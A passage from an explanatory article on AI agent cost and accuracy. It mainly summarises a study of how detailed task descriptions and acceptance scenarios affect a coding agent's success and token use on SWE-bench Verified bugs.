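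The two methods didn't have equal token budgets. Some of the 54-point loss occurred because the prompted system rarely wrote the keyword that marked its final answer, even when it had reached one. After Patil and colleagues trained the model for both roles, the system scored 72%, which on 50 problems is not clearly different from 78%. Its checker still rejected some correct steps and approved an incorrect one that treated 150% as 0.15.

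### A clearer description of the task

The person who sets a task can do some of the planning in advance by describing exactly what the result must do. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, measured the effect on a coding agent that used the Kimi K3 model. The agent worked on five bugs from SWE-bench Verified, each described in 12 ways. It attempted each description 15 times at each of three effort levels, for a total of 2,700 runs.

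The fullest description includes a user's account of the problem, a list of requirements, and acceptance scenarios, which are concrete cases the repaired program must handle. For example, for a bug that silently changes how a data library stores certain numbers, the scenario is that a specified operation on a 32-bit integer must still produce a 32-bit integer. The least detailed description, the raw one, is only the output of a failing test, which an engineer in a hurry might paste in.

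On one bug in the astronomy library Astropy, the agent succeeded in 47% of its runs (7 of 15) when it worked from the raw test output at low effort. At high and maximum effort, its estimated success rate was 99%. With the ten structured descriptions, it succeeded in 99.6% of runs across all effort levels, or about two failures in 450 runs. Even if both failures happened at low effort, the agent would have succeeded in 148 of 150 runs at that level.

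The raw output shows what went wrong, but the model has to infer what the program should have done. It can work this out by reasoning longer, or the description can state it in a sentence. The sentence takes the agent far fewer tokens. Going from low to maximum effort multiplied the cost of working on this bug by about 6.5, while the full structured description was shorter than the raw output (563 tokens compared with 957). But these figures leave out the tokens and time Smékal spent drafting the descriptions with another model and editing them by hand, which a full comparison would include.

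The gain in accuracy comes from one bug at one effort level. On four of the five bugs, the agent succeeded at least 98% of the time overall, so better descriptions could hardly improve the result. Across all five bugs, removing parts of the description had no measurable effect on success.

The effect on cost is clearer. Cutting the full description down to the user's account raised the cost by 29.7% on average, with a range of 13% to 115% across bugs. Removing the acceptance scenarios had the largest effect at low effort, where it increased the number of turns by 20.1%, compared with 2.1% at maximum effort. Removing the success criteria, which state the same requirements in general terms, made no measurable difference. At low effort, the raw test output had the lowest cost of any description on four of the five bugs, so headings and templates don't explain the token savings. A good first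 step before running an agent at low effort is to write down a few exact cases that the result must satisfy.
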